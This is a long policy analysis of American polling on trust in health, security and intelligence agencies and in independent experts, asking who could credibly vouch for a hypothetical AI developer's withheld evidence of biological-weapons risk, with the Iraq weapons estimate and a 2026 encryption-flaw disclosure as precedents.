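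Republicans' trust in the agencies has recovered, but many doubt the agencies' independence. In the same poll, 54% of Republicans agreed that leaders' personal beliefs influenced the agencies' recommendations too much. KFF found in January 2026 that only 33% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats had at least some confidence in federal health agencies to act without outside interference. The figures were 40% and 44% for confidence that the agencies would base decisions on science rather than officials' personal views.

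This is one of the few points on which the parties agree, and it matters for an attester, whose main value is its independence. Anyone who already believed Larkfield would not need a second opinion. A Republican who trusts the CDC because it is finally on her side has that reason to believe it only as long as it stays there. Brian Castrucci, who heads the de Beaumont Foundation, told Grabenstein it remained to be seen whether Republican support would drop again under another Democratic president. What happened between 2019 and 2021 suggests that it could, though the pandemic and the change of president came too close together for polls to separate their effects.

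In its 2026 poll, Harvard also asked people how much they had trusted the CDC before Trump's current term. Ninety per cent of Democrats and 52% of Republicans recalled trusting it a great deal or somewhat. The Democratic figure is close to the 92% that Harvard measured in March 2025, but the Republican figure is well below that month's 63%. Some Republicans may have already come to trust the agency more in Trump's first two months, or they may have remembered trusting it less than they had. Republican trust rose by about 15 points under the new leadership if the first explanation is right, but hardly changed if the second is.

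### Scientists outside government

Opinion of scientists has been much steadier. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults from 20 to 26 October 2025. Pew asked how much confidence people had in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". A random half of the sample, 2,565 people, rated scientists, and 77% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in them. The share was 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans, including people who lean toward each party. The other half rated medical scientists, and 79% had at least a fair amount of confidence in them.

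Republican confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic, from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021, and has stayed between 61% and 66% since. Republican trust in the CDC, as measured by KFF, fell about twice as much, by 50 points between March 2020 and September 2023. Democrats' trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell later, from 88% in autumn 2023 to 64% in autumn 2025, while their confidence in scientists went from 86% to 90%.

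Pew's question is about good intentions and KFF's is about reliable information, so they don't compare perfectly. The Harvard poll avoids this difficulty because it used one question and one scale for several bodies in the same few weeks. These are the shares who trusted each body's health recommendations a great deal or somewhat:

| Body | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
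| University scientists and researchers | 78% | 87% | 78% | 69% |
| State health department | 66% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| NIH | 53% | 39% | 50% | 69% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 53% | 37% | 49% | 71% |
| CDC | 50% | 34% | 47% | 67% |

Democrats trusted university scientists 53 points more than the CDC, while Republicans' trust in the two differed by no more than two points. Among Democrats, then, trust in scientists has become almost entirely separate from trust in federal science agencies. Republicans' opinions of the two also diverged after 2020, though less sharply, and have since converged. If the earlier questions about Trump lowered Democrats' trust in federal agencies, they evidently did not lower their trust in university scientists.

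Much of the research that NIH funds takes place in universities. Democrats would therefore initially trust a virologist far more if she reviewed Larkfield's transcripts as a professor than if she reviewed them for NIH. Republicans as a group would trust her about equally in either job. Her employer is a source cue, which is information about a speaker that listeners use to judge what she says.

Many Republicans trust university scientists, but few trust them strongly. Only 19% of Republicans trusted them a great deal, compared with 51% of Democrats. Pew found that education makes little difference among Republicans. Some 15% of Republican graduates and 13% of non-graduates had a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 56% and 37% among Democrats. Better-informed Republicans would therefore not necessarily find a panel of professors more convincing.

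### NIH and other agencies

The Harvard poll gives little reason to think Americans trust NIH much more than the CDC, although NIH issues far less advice to the public and most people have had less reason to quarrel with it. Trust in NIH and the FDA was within five points of trust in the CDC in each party. People seem to have been judging the administration rather than the individual agencies. The 2025 poll did not ask about trust in NIH on its own, so there is no earlier NIH figure for comparison.

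Grabenstein reports that in a March 2026 poll by Annenberg, Jamieson's centre, around six in ten Americans found the CDC, NIH and the FDA trustworthy, while about three-quarters or more trusted medical societies such as the American Medical Association. In August 2026, Annenberg's surveys still showed the decline in trust since the start of Trump's second term, although people's confidence in their own healthcare providers remained high (Rozansky, 2026, *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*). In the Harvard poll, nearly nine in ten adults trusted doctors' health recommendations, and about as many trusted nurses'. In KFF's summer poll, 86% trusted their own doctor or healthcare provider. However, a family doctor has no access to Larkfield's transcripts and would not know how to interpret them.

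The partisan gap in trust in state health departments was only seven points in the Harvard poll, perhaps because some departments answer to Republican governors and others to Democratic ones. But trust in them also fell, from 80% to 66% in a year, and few of them have anyone who could assess an AI model.

Some federal agencies that do scientific work are still popular, so Americans have not turned against government science as such. The National Weather Service was among the best-liked of the 12 federal agencies in a Pew survey of October 2026 (Atske (2026), in *How Americans View Federal Agencies*). In Gallup's September poll, 53% of Americans rated NASA excellent or good, about twice the CDC's share. However, anyone can check a weather forecast within a few days, and in Lupia's terms this verification keeps the forecaster honest. If an agency vouched for hidden evidence about a virus, the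 public would have no similar way to check its claim.

### What trust questions leave out

None of the respondents in these polls judged a claim about weapons, and trust in the same speaker varies by subject. AP's *Mistrust of US government information is rising across major issues* (2026) reports on a September 2026 poll that asked about federal information topic by topic. Majorities had little or no trust in it on elections and politics, foreign affairs or the environment. A claim about AI biorisk concerns both health and national security. A mother who doubts the CDC on her child's measles vaccine has thought about that vaccine, perhaps for years, but she has probably never considered whether the CDC can judge an AI model. Her answer about vaccines may be a poor predictor of how she would react to the agency's claims about AI biorisk.

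The survey question closest to biological threats comes from the 2025 Harvard poll. Among about 810 people, 82% wanted the CDC to make protection against new viruses that could cause a pandemic a top priority. Americans evidently see this as the CDC's job, but the question didn't measure whether they would believe what the agency announced.

In the same poll, about half of those asked to assess the CDC's prospects expected it to function worse over the next four years, and 72% of that group were very concerned that it would downplay important health problems such as outbreaks. They suspected it of keeping quiet about danger, much as Ben suspected the Trade Office. If they reason as he did, they would dismiss a CDC assurance that Larkfield's model was safe, but a CDC warning that it was dangerous could do a lot to persuade them.

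Questions about how much people trust a source cannot measure this difference. If a pollster asked Ben how much he trusted Calder, he might say "not too much", and he might say the same about the Trade Office, although he would take Calder's reassurances and the Trade Office's warnings seriously. A poll could measure the difference by asking people whether they would believe the CDC if it said a model was dangerous, and then whether they would believe it if it said the model was safe.

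A party's level of trust can also change because its membership changes. KFF, Harvard and Gallup draw a new sample for each poll, so they don't follow the same Republicans from 2020 to 2026. If 60 of a party's 100 members trust the CDC, and ten of those 60 leave while ten distrustful people join, the share who trust the agency falls to 50% although nobody has changed their mind. Kennedy's following might produce such a shift. KFF found that 45% of adults supported his "Make America Healthy Again" movement, and about a third of the supporters were neither Republicans nor Republican leaners. Some of them may change party because of him.

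Turnover in party membership could easily explain the four-point rise among Republicans in the Harvard poll, but not the Democrats' fall from 92% to 34%, because more than half of all Democrats would have had to leave within a year and be replaced by people who distrusted the CDC. Most of that fall must have come from people who changed their minds about the agency, or at least changed what they told pollsters. Only a survey that re-interviewed the same people could show how many changed, and whether they would change back under a different president.

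## Surveys and precedents on American trust in security and intelligence agencies

If half the country doubts the CDC, Larkfield could ask another part of the government to vouch for its claim. The FBI, the CIA, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the armed forces already keep secrets about weapons. They would be most useful for this if they could convince people who dismiss the health agencies.

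### Who thinks well of the security agencies

Polls with different questions disagreed about which party trusted the CDC more, so it is safest to compare the two kinds of agency within one survey. Two surveys from late summer 2025 allow this. Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound as Democrats’ Views Shift More Negative* (2025) reports whether 3,554 adults had favourable or unfavourable views of 16 agencies. Hiester's *Republicans’ views of DOJ, FBI improve, Democrats’ worsen* gives that survey's figures for the FBI. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports how many people thought each agency was doing an excellent or good job. Both surveys count people who lean towards a party as members of it.

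| Survey and measure | Agency | Republicans | Democrats | Party ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2025, favourable view | CDC | 40% | 69% | Democrats by 29 |
| | Health and Human Services | 51% | 47% | Republicans by 4 |
| | FBI | 54% | 45% | Republicans by 9 |
| | Justice Department | 51% | 28% | Republicans by 23 |
| | DHS | 68% | 26% | Republicans by 42 |
| Gallup, September 2025, excellent or good job | CDC | not given | not given | similarly low in both |
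| | FBI | 51% | 23% | Republicans by 28 |
| | Defense Department | 74% | 26% | Republicans by 48 |
| | DHS | 73% | 14% | Republicans by 59 |

(Gallup's article gives the Republican percentages and the gaps, and the Democratic percentages here come from subtracting one from the other.)

A security agency could reach some Republicans whom the CDC cannot. In the Pew survey, 49% of Republicans had an unfavourable view of the CDC and 68% had a favourable view of DHS. At least 17% of Republicans must therefore have held both views, which is about a third of those who disliked the CDC. The real overlap is probably larger. The same calculation for the FBI gives a minimum overlap of only 3%.

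Democrats who have lost faith in the CDC have much less reason to turn to security and intelligence agencies. In August 2025, Democrats still thought far better of the CDC than of DHS or the FBI, and their later disillusionment with the CDC came from their view of the administration, which also runs the security agencies.

The FBI divides the parties least, but Democrats' opinion of it depends on the question. Nearly half of Democrats viewed the bureau favourably in Pew's survey, while fewer than a quarter told Gallup a month later that it was doing a good job. Some may respect the FBI as an institution but dislike how its current leaders run it. An attestation would carry both the bureau's name and its director's, so it is hard to know which figure better predicts whether Democrats would trust it.

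Polls are less informative about the CIA and the NSA. The CIA's rating fell from 40% in September 2024 (Gallup, 2024) to 30% a year later. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a poll of 1,063 adult citizens in February 2026, found that 29% trusted the NSA, 29% distrusted it, and 42% took neither side or had no opinion. The NSA would therefore start with fewer opponents than the CIA, which 37% distrusted, but many people might form their first strong impression of it from the attestation itself.

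Among the public as a whole, the security agencies have no clear advantage. Atske reports that in Pew's autumn 2026 survey, 48% of Americans viewed the FBI favourably, 47% the CDC, 44% Health and Human Services and 43% DHS. The armed forces' standing may have fallen too. *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Defense Department's rating was at a new low in Gallup's latest poll. *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support among Republicans fell in the same poll, so the 2025 figure of 74% may overstate how many of them would now believe the Pentagon.

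### Ratings that change with the president

Pew's figures suggest that elections affect views of security agencies more than views of health agencies, even though security agencies do not advise parents on vaccines. Between 2024 and 2025, the partisan gap in views of DHS went from a 16-point Democratic lead to a 42-point Republican lead, a swing of 58 points. The swing was 45 points for the Justice Department and 39 for Health and Human Services, but only 16 for the CDC.

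Immigration explains much of the change at DHS. The department includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which 72% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats viewed favourably. A Democrat who disliked the deportation campaign could easily rate the whole department poorly, including the staff who work on biological threats rather than immigration.

The pattern reversed when Joe Biden replaced Trump. Gallup found that between 2019 and 2021, Republicans' ratings fell by 41 points for DHS, 34 for the CIA, and an average of 25 across 13 agencies, while Democrats' ratings of most agencies rose. The CDC lost even more Republican support than DHS did, but it was also responding to a pandemic.

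These shifts undermine the case for relying on a security agency when people stop believing a health agency, because a new president can lead the same people to lose trust in both. In 2021, a Republican who had just lost faith in the CDC was also likely to think less of DHS and the CIA. For a while in 2025, Democrats still favoured the CDC while Republicans favoured DHS, so a joint statement could have reached both parties. By September 2026, Republicans also rated the CDC more highly than Democrats did.

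Surveys about the intelligence agencies as a group are more encouraging. The University of Texas at Austin has sponsored annual polls on the subject since Trump's first term, when he accused the agencies of spying on his campaign and rejected their findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election. *Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (Slick, Busby and Burns, 2019) found that confidence was still bipartisan. *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence in 2020* (Busby, Oswal and Slick, 2021) found that support was still broad in summer 2020. Support stayed strong under Biden, but *2022 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (Slick, Busby and Nguyen) found growing partisanship in the 2021 and 2022 results. *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) described the partisanship in the 2023 and 2024 polls as "increasingly entrenched."

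The Texas polls found that most Americans consider the agencies vital to protecting the country and effective at their work. But people also need to think an attester is honest, and a voter could believe that the CIA is very good at deceiving foreign governments without having any more confidence in what it tells Americans.

### The case for a security agency

The security agencies' best qualification is that a developer could show them everything. They have cleared staff, secure rooms and networks, and long practice in limiting who sees a document. Federal law allows up to ten years in prison for leaking some kinds of classified information. Larkfield could give them its full transcripts with less fear of an online leak than if it gave them to a university panel.

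Intelligence agencies also know about weapons and the people who want them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) notes that military intelligence also addresses biological threats and that nine Defense Department bodies belong to the intelligence community. Congress set up a National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center to manage all intelligence work on biosecurity and foreign biological threats, according to the statute on govinfo. The center's place in government may change, since a Senate bill on congress.wiki includes a section on transferring it.

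Penalties for leaking do less to make the public believe an agency than penalties for lying would. In Lupia's model, a listener can believe a stranger who would be punished for lying. Secrecy law instead punishes disclosure, whether true or false, so an official who knew that an attestation misrepresented the transcripts could go to prison for publishing the passages that proved it. Congressional committees and inspectors general can check classified work legally, and their involvement would do more than the threat of prosecution to make an agency's statement believable.

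### The case against

Intelligence agencies routinely keep their methods secret, even when revealing one would be harmless. An agency that rarely explains itself would find it harder than a university would to give a full account of what it saw, and readers could not easily tell whether it had left something out to protect the public or from habit.

These agencies exist to find threats, and new threats can bring them money and authority. Listeners who know this should discount their warnings. If Ben is as sceptical of an agency as he is of Calder, its warning will barely move him, but a reassurance from the same agency would persuade him much more. A security agency might therefore be most persuasive about Larkfield's claim if it found the company's fears exaggerated.

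Few biologists speak publicly for the security agencies, and the government may not have enough biologists. NSCEB (2024), the congressional commission on biotechnology and national security, proposed requiring the Defense Department and the armed services to report how many biotechnology positions they needed, how many they had filled and what made hiring difficult. The proposal suggests that Congress did not have a reliable count. A department could borrow virologists from NIH or a university, but much of the expertise behind its attestation would then come from outside the department.

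### The Iraq weapons estimate

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq is the standard example of a wrong official statement about hidden evidence of weapons. Democratic senators requested the estimate, a joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, in September, while President George W. Bush was making the case for war. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also judged that most parts of Iraq's biological programme were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War.

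The public got a shorter white paper a week before the Senate voted to authorise force. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements by removing caveats such as "we judge". The white paper also left out which agencies disagreed. The public therefore read a more confident account than people with clearance did.

The evidence on biological weapons was especially weak. The agencies believed that Iraq was making germs in mobile laboratories, mainly because of an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American analysts relied on reports the Germans passed on. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council and cited several human sources. One supporting source was a defector whom the Defense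 Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator, in a notice that analysts overlooked when they prepared the estimate.

Powell was an unusually persuasive messenger because people thought him reluctant to go to war and so did not expect him to argue for it. In a Gallup poll just before his speech, 63% of Americans trusted him more than Bush on Iraq, and 24% trusted Bush more. But he was relying on the agencies' evidence, including false claims from the informant known as Curveball, and his reluctance did not make that evidence more reliable.

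Hans Blix, who led the UN weapons inspectors, told the Security Council in March 2003 that inspections related to mobile laboratories had found no evidence of banned activity. The invasion of Iraq began less than two weeks later. American investigators then spent more than a year searching the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

The Senate committee found that the agencies had overstated most of the estimate's main judgements or lacked the intelligence to support them. In 2005 a presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong" about almost all of Iraq's weapons and concluded that Curveball had made up his account. Neither inquiry found that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, although Bush had not authorised the commission to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. A later Senate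 report examined this and criticised the administration, but most of the committee's Republicans opposed it.

So honest analysts could have produced much of this error. The analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, gave too much weight to reports that fitted the assumption and treated weak sources as if they confirmed one another. Analysts who already believed that AI models were dangerous could make the same mistakes with Larkfield's transcripts, and secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing.

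Americans increasingly distrusted the Bush administration's claims about Iraq's weapons, but opinion divided along political lines. The share who told Gallup that the administration had deliberately misled them about the weapons rose from 31% in June 2003 to 53% in autumn 2005. Yet in October 2004, after the official search had reported its failure, the Program on International Policy Attitudes found that 72% of Bush's supporters still believed Iraq had possessed such weapons or a major programme to develop them, compared with 26% of supporters of his opponent, John Kerry.

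These polls measured views of the president's honesty and Iraq's weapons, so they do not show how far trust in the CIA fell. The bipartisan confidence Slick and colleagues found in 2019 suggests that the lasting damage to the agencies' general reputation was limited. Analysts now have to explain their sources, uncertainty and disagreements more fully, as they did when the agencies split over the origin of COVID-19. Still, anyone who wants to reject a secret assessment of AI and biological weapons can point to Iraq, and an agency could answer only by disclosing more than it did about Iraq.

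### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026), its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of the members named in the two articles runs a health agency.

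The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). The report is due at the start of February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the president wanted the country to remain the leader in superintelligence and to put the American people's interests first (Political Wire, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, 2026). He also wants to prevent regulation that would stifle innovation (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

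Intelligence chiefs usually have a reason to emphasise threats. This one leads a group that is also supposed to keep American AI ahead, which makes him look more like the minister behind the Trade Office. If the report finds little danger of biological misuse, sceptics will suspect that it reached the conclusion the administration wanted. A warning of serious danger should be credible even to many Democrats, because it would make the administration's light-touch approach harder to defend.

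Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton has received mostly positive reviews in Washington so far for chairing the task force. Approval among officials and lobbyists is a poor guide to what voters will believe, though it may help with legislators. In any case, a general report on risks and opportunities would be an attestation only if its authors had examined evidence that developers withhold and said what they had seen.

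### The hidden flaws in encryption

A second test came from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They did not name the companies or the affected algorithms. The public had to decide whether to believe in a danger without being told the details, much as it would with Larkfield's transcripts.

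Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) backed the American account the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

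Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December that their models had found flaws in encryption. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that each company had found flaws separately while testing unreleased models. They had told the government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods and will move their own systems to safer encryption by mid-2027.

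The NCSC evidently accepted the discovery as real. It had better grounds for doing so than the public did, because its American partner had told it about the flaws through classified channels and it employs people who can judge a cryptographic attack. But Whitehouse did not explain how the NCSC had checked the finding. The confirmation is strong evidence if its experts worked through the mathematics themselves, and mostly a repetition of Washington's announcement if they relied on the NSA's assurance.

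The companies' behaviour is further evidence that the flaws are real. Two competitors reached similar findings separately, which is harder to dismiss than agreement between two agencies that read the same file. Both also brought forward an expensive change to their own systems by several years, so listeners can see, in Lupia's terms, what the speakers are giving up. Each company may gain from seeming to have a model powerful enough to break encryption, but that would not explain why the NSA and the NCSC agreed with them.

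The NSA's warning may persuade some people who normally distrust the agency. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption so that it could read more messages. Someone who remembers this might expect it to keep quiet about a new flaw and exploit it. To that person, the NSA's decision to urge people towards stronger encryption would seem to go against its interests. A more suspicious person might wonder whether the NSA has a way into the new encryption.

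The reaction outside government is harder to interpret. Bitcoin depends on signatures that some kinds of cryptographic flaw could undermine, though the companies have not said whether what they found could do so. Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% after their statement and lost the gain the same day, according to The Rupture Brief. Traders may have believed that there was no immediate threat and then doubted it, but small movements in bitcoin's price have many causes.

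Larkfield's attester would have a harder job than the NCSC. A cleared mathematician can test whether a proposed attack on an algorithm works, but nobody can confirm "meaningful uplift" as conclusively, because it depends on which novices took part, what the tasks were and how much help counts as meaningful. A British agency could truthfully confirm that Larkfield's transcripts were genuine and still disagree with the company about the danger.

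The American agencies also issued messages that appeared to conflict. In their joint statement, the three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both can be true if the flaws are serious but hard to exploit soon. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, and readers with less time to investigate could accept whichever they preferred.

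## Surveys of whom Americans want to test AI

Someone who dislikes the CDC or the NSA might still want it to check an AI model, so ratings of agencies are only indirect evidence about Larkfield's attester. Since 2025, pollsters have also asked Americans whom they want to test, regulate or govern AI. None of these polls directly measures whether people would believe what a tester announces, and the figures vary a lot with the wording of the questions.

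### Independent experts come first

The question closest to Larkfield's case comes from a 2025 Gallup survey. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% of Americans thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. The shares add up to 157%, so people could evidently give more than one answer, and at least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. The article does not break these answers down by party.

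People can want a group to test AI and still doubt its results. When pollsters ask about trust, every group scores lower, but the order stays the same. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, which asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that promotes new ways to govern AI, asked whom people trusted to govern it. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports which three bodies people most trusted to regulate AI.

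| Survey | What people were choosing | Independent experts | Federal government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup in Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI for safety | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Whom they trust to govern AI | 56% | 35% | not given |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | 43% | 20% | 15% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Three most trusted to regulate AI | 48% | 33% (a new AI agency) | 21% |

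In the three surveys from 2025, independent experts led the federal government by 21 to 24 points, even though the questions were very different.

The sponsors had a stake in the answers. Fathom's report treats the demand for oversight as an opening for "innovative governance approaches", and Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent testing. But Anthropic also published a survey result that put AI companies below every other institution, which is hard to explain as self-promotion. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how such AI develops. Scientific organisations and national regulators ranked in the top three places, and AI companies fourth.

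None of these figures covers universities or the armed forces separately. Judging by their ratings on other subjects, universities would presumably do well with both parties, while the Pentagon would probably divide Republicans and Democrats.

### Where the parties differ

Party makes very little difference when a survey describes the tester as independent but doesn't name it. Fathom found consistent support for independent experts across party lines. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a June 2026 poll in which 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans wanted independent third parties to review the most powerful models. That question mentioned no drawback, which made it easy to agree with. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards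 "even if it slows down AI development", so mentioning a drawback apparently deters few people.

Each party's confidence in the government has followed the presidency. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Pew's 2026 sample was 5,119 adults (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Most of the reversal had probably happened by March 2025, two months into Trump's term, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, according to a separate Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026).

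Republicans were 16 points more sceptical than Democrats in 2024, and Democrats were 13 points more sceptical than Republicans in 2026, a swing of 29 points. Between 2024 and 2025, Pew measured swings of 16 points in favourable views of the CDC and 39 points for its parent department, Health and Human Services. The swing on AI regulation falls between those two, although hardly anyone has personal experience of AI regulation and no federal AI agency has issued instructions to parents. This suggests that people answered mainly according to who was president.

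Republicans and Democrats have also begun to differ in their opinions of the industry. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. A developer that vouched for its own model would now face more scepticism from Democrats than from Republicans, though most people in both parties would doubt it. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

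Majorities of both parties still want more regulation. In Navigator's October poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents did. If Navigator's and Pew's figures held for the same Democrats, at least 48% of them would want more regulation from a government they do not expect to regulate well. A Democrat can think the Commerce Department should have the power to stop Larkfield's model without believing the department when it says the model is safe. Verasight's poll fits this reading. Its question was about the government's authority, not whether people believe its account of the facts, and 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety.

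### Worry about AI and biological weapons

The same poll, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 how concerned they were about "AI being used to help develop biological or chemical weapons". Of these, 48% were very concerned, 39% somewhat concerned and 13% not at all concerned. Weapons ranked second of six worries by the share who were very concerned, behind large-scale cyberattacks (51%) and just ahead of job loss (47%) and AI that humans can no longer control (46%). With a margin of error of 2.8 points, these four are close to a tie. Only falling behind China, at 25%, was clearly a lesser worry.

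The question probably inflated the total, because it introduced the idea of AI-made weapons and offered no answer between "somewhat concerned" and "not at all concerned", so anyone slightly uneasy had to choose "somewhat". Anthropic's survey listed 20 possible harms and asked people to flag those that concerned them personally. Majorities flagged only job loss (64%), dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). Fewer than half flagged terrorism, the closest item Anthropic mentions to a biological attack, though more people flagged it than AI "going rogue". Similarly, when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

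Nearly nine in ten Americans say AI-assisted weapons concern them when asked, but far fewer seem to think about them unprompted. Navigator's figures don show how many, because they combine "dangerous weapons" with cyberattacks, scams and threats to humanity in one option, which 44% of people placed among their top two concerns.

Verasight's tables break down worry about weapons by age but not by party. They show that 59% of people aged 65 and over were very concerned, compared with 34% of those under 30. The evidence on party is only indirect. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. The partisan gap can be much smaller for a specific harm, such as job loss, which worried 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans in Anthropic's survey. Democrats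 are probably more worried about biological weapons too, but the gap could be a few points or more than 20.

### After the disputes of 2026

In June 2026 the government and Anthropic argued in public about whether a new model was safe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by autumn even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Trump was resisting one. These events could have changed what people wanted from the government.

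The best evidence on the early part of this period comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of the same 1,241 people in February and March and again in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance. It rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, so the partisan gap stayed about the same. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. This suggests that the survey could detect a real change in opinion, and that views on regulation changed little.

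The interviews ended on 19 July, however, and AI became a much bigger political issue afterwards. In Navigator's polls, the share of Americans who put AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026 and 21% in October. Support for more regulation rose by only six points between December and October. People seem to have kept roughly the same opinions but started to care more about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share who felt angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

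Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

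Like Ben with the Trade Office, these voters would learn little if CAISSI announced that Larkfield's model was safe, but they would have good reason to take a warning from CAISSI seriously.

It is unknown whether the events of 2026 changed whom people want to test AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026, but the summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) includes no new figure on who should do the testing.

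### When the independent expert has a name

None of these results is about CAISSI, under that name or either of its earlier ones, and none comes from a question about who should verify evidence that the public cannot see. The polls show that Americans of both parties like the idea of independent experts, but they don't show support for any particular body.

The wording accounts for much of the support for independent experts. Navigator's option described them as "outside the government and artificial intelligence industry", so respondents were told the experts were independent, which a real attester would have to prove. The option also named no one. One respondent may picture a professor of virology and another a retired army doctor, and both choose the same answer. Nor can respondents hold donors, former employers or past mistakes against experts who aren't named.

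CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints, so it does not fit Navigator's description. METR and SecureBio are outside government but depend on developers for access. The word "scientist" is also less neutral than "expert". The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

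Verasight's poll included a small experiment on how naming a proposal's sponsor affects support. Half the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and the other half read the same proposal from "a Senator". Among Republicans, 59% supported it without his name and 48% with it. If about a third of each half were Republicans, the true drop could be from about one point to about 20. Sanders is far better known, and far more partisan, than any group that tests AI models. Naming an obscure institute would reduce support less at first, but might reduce it more later if a politician or cable news host took up the institute's report.

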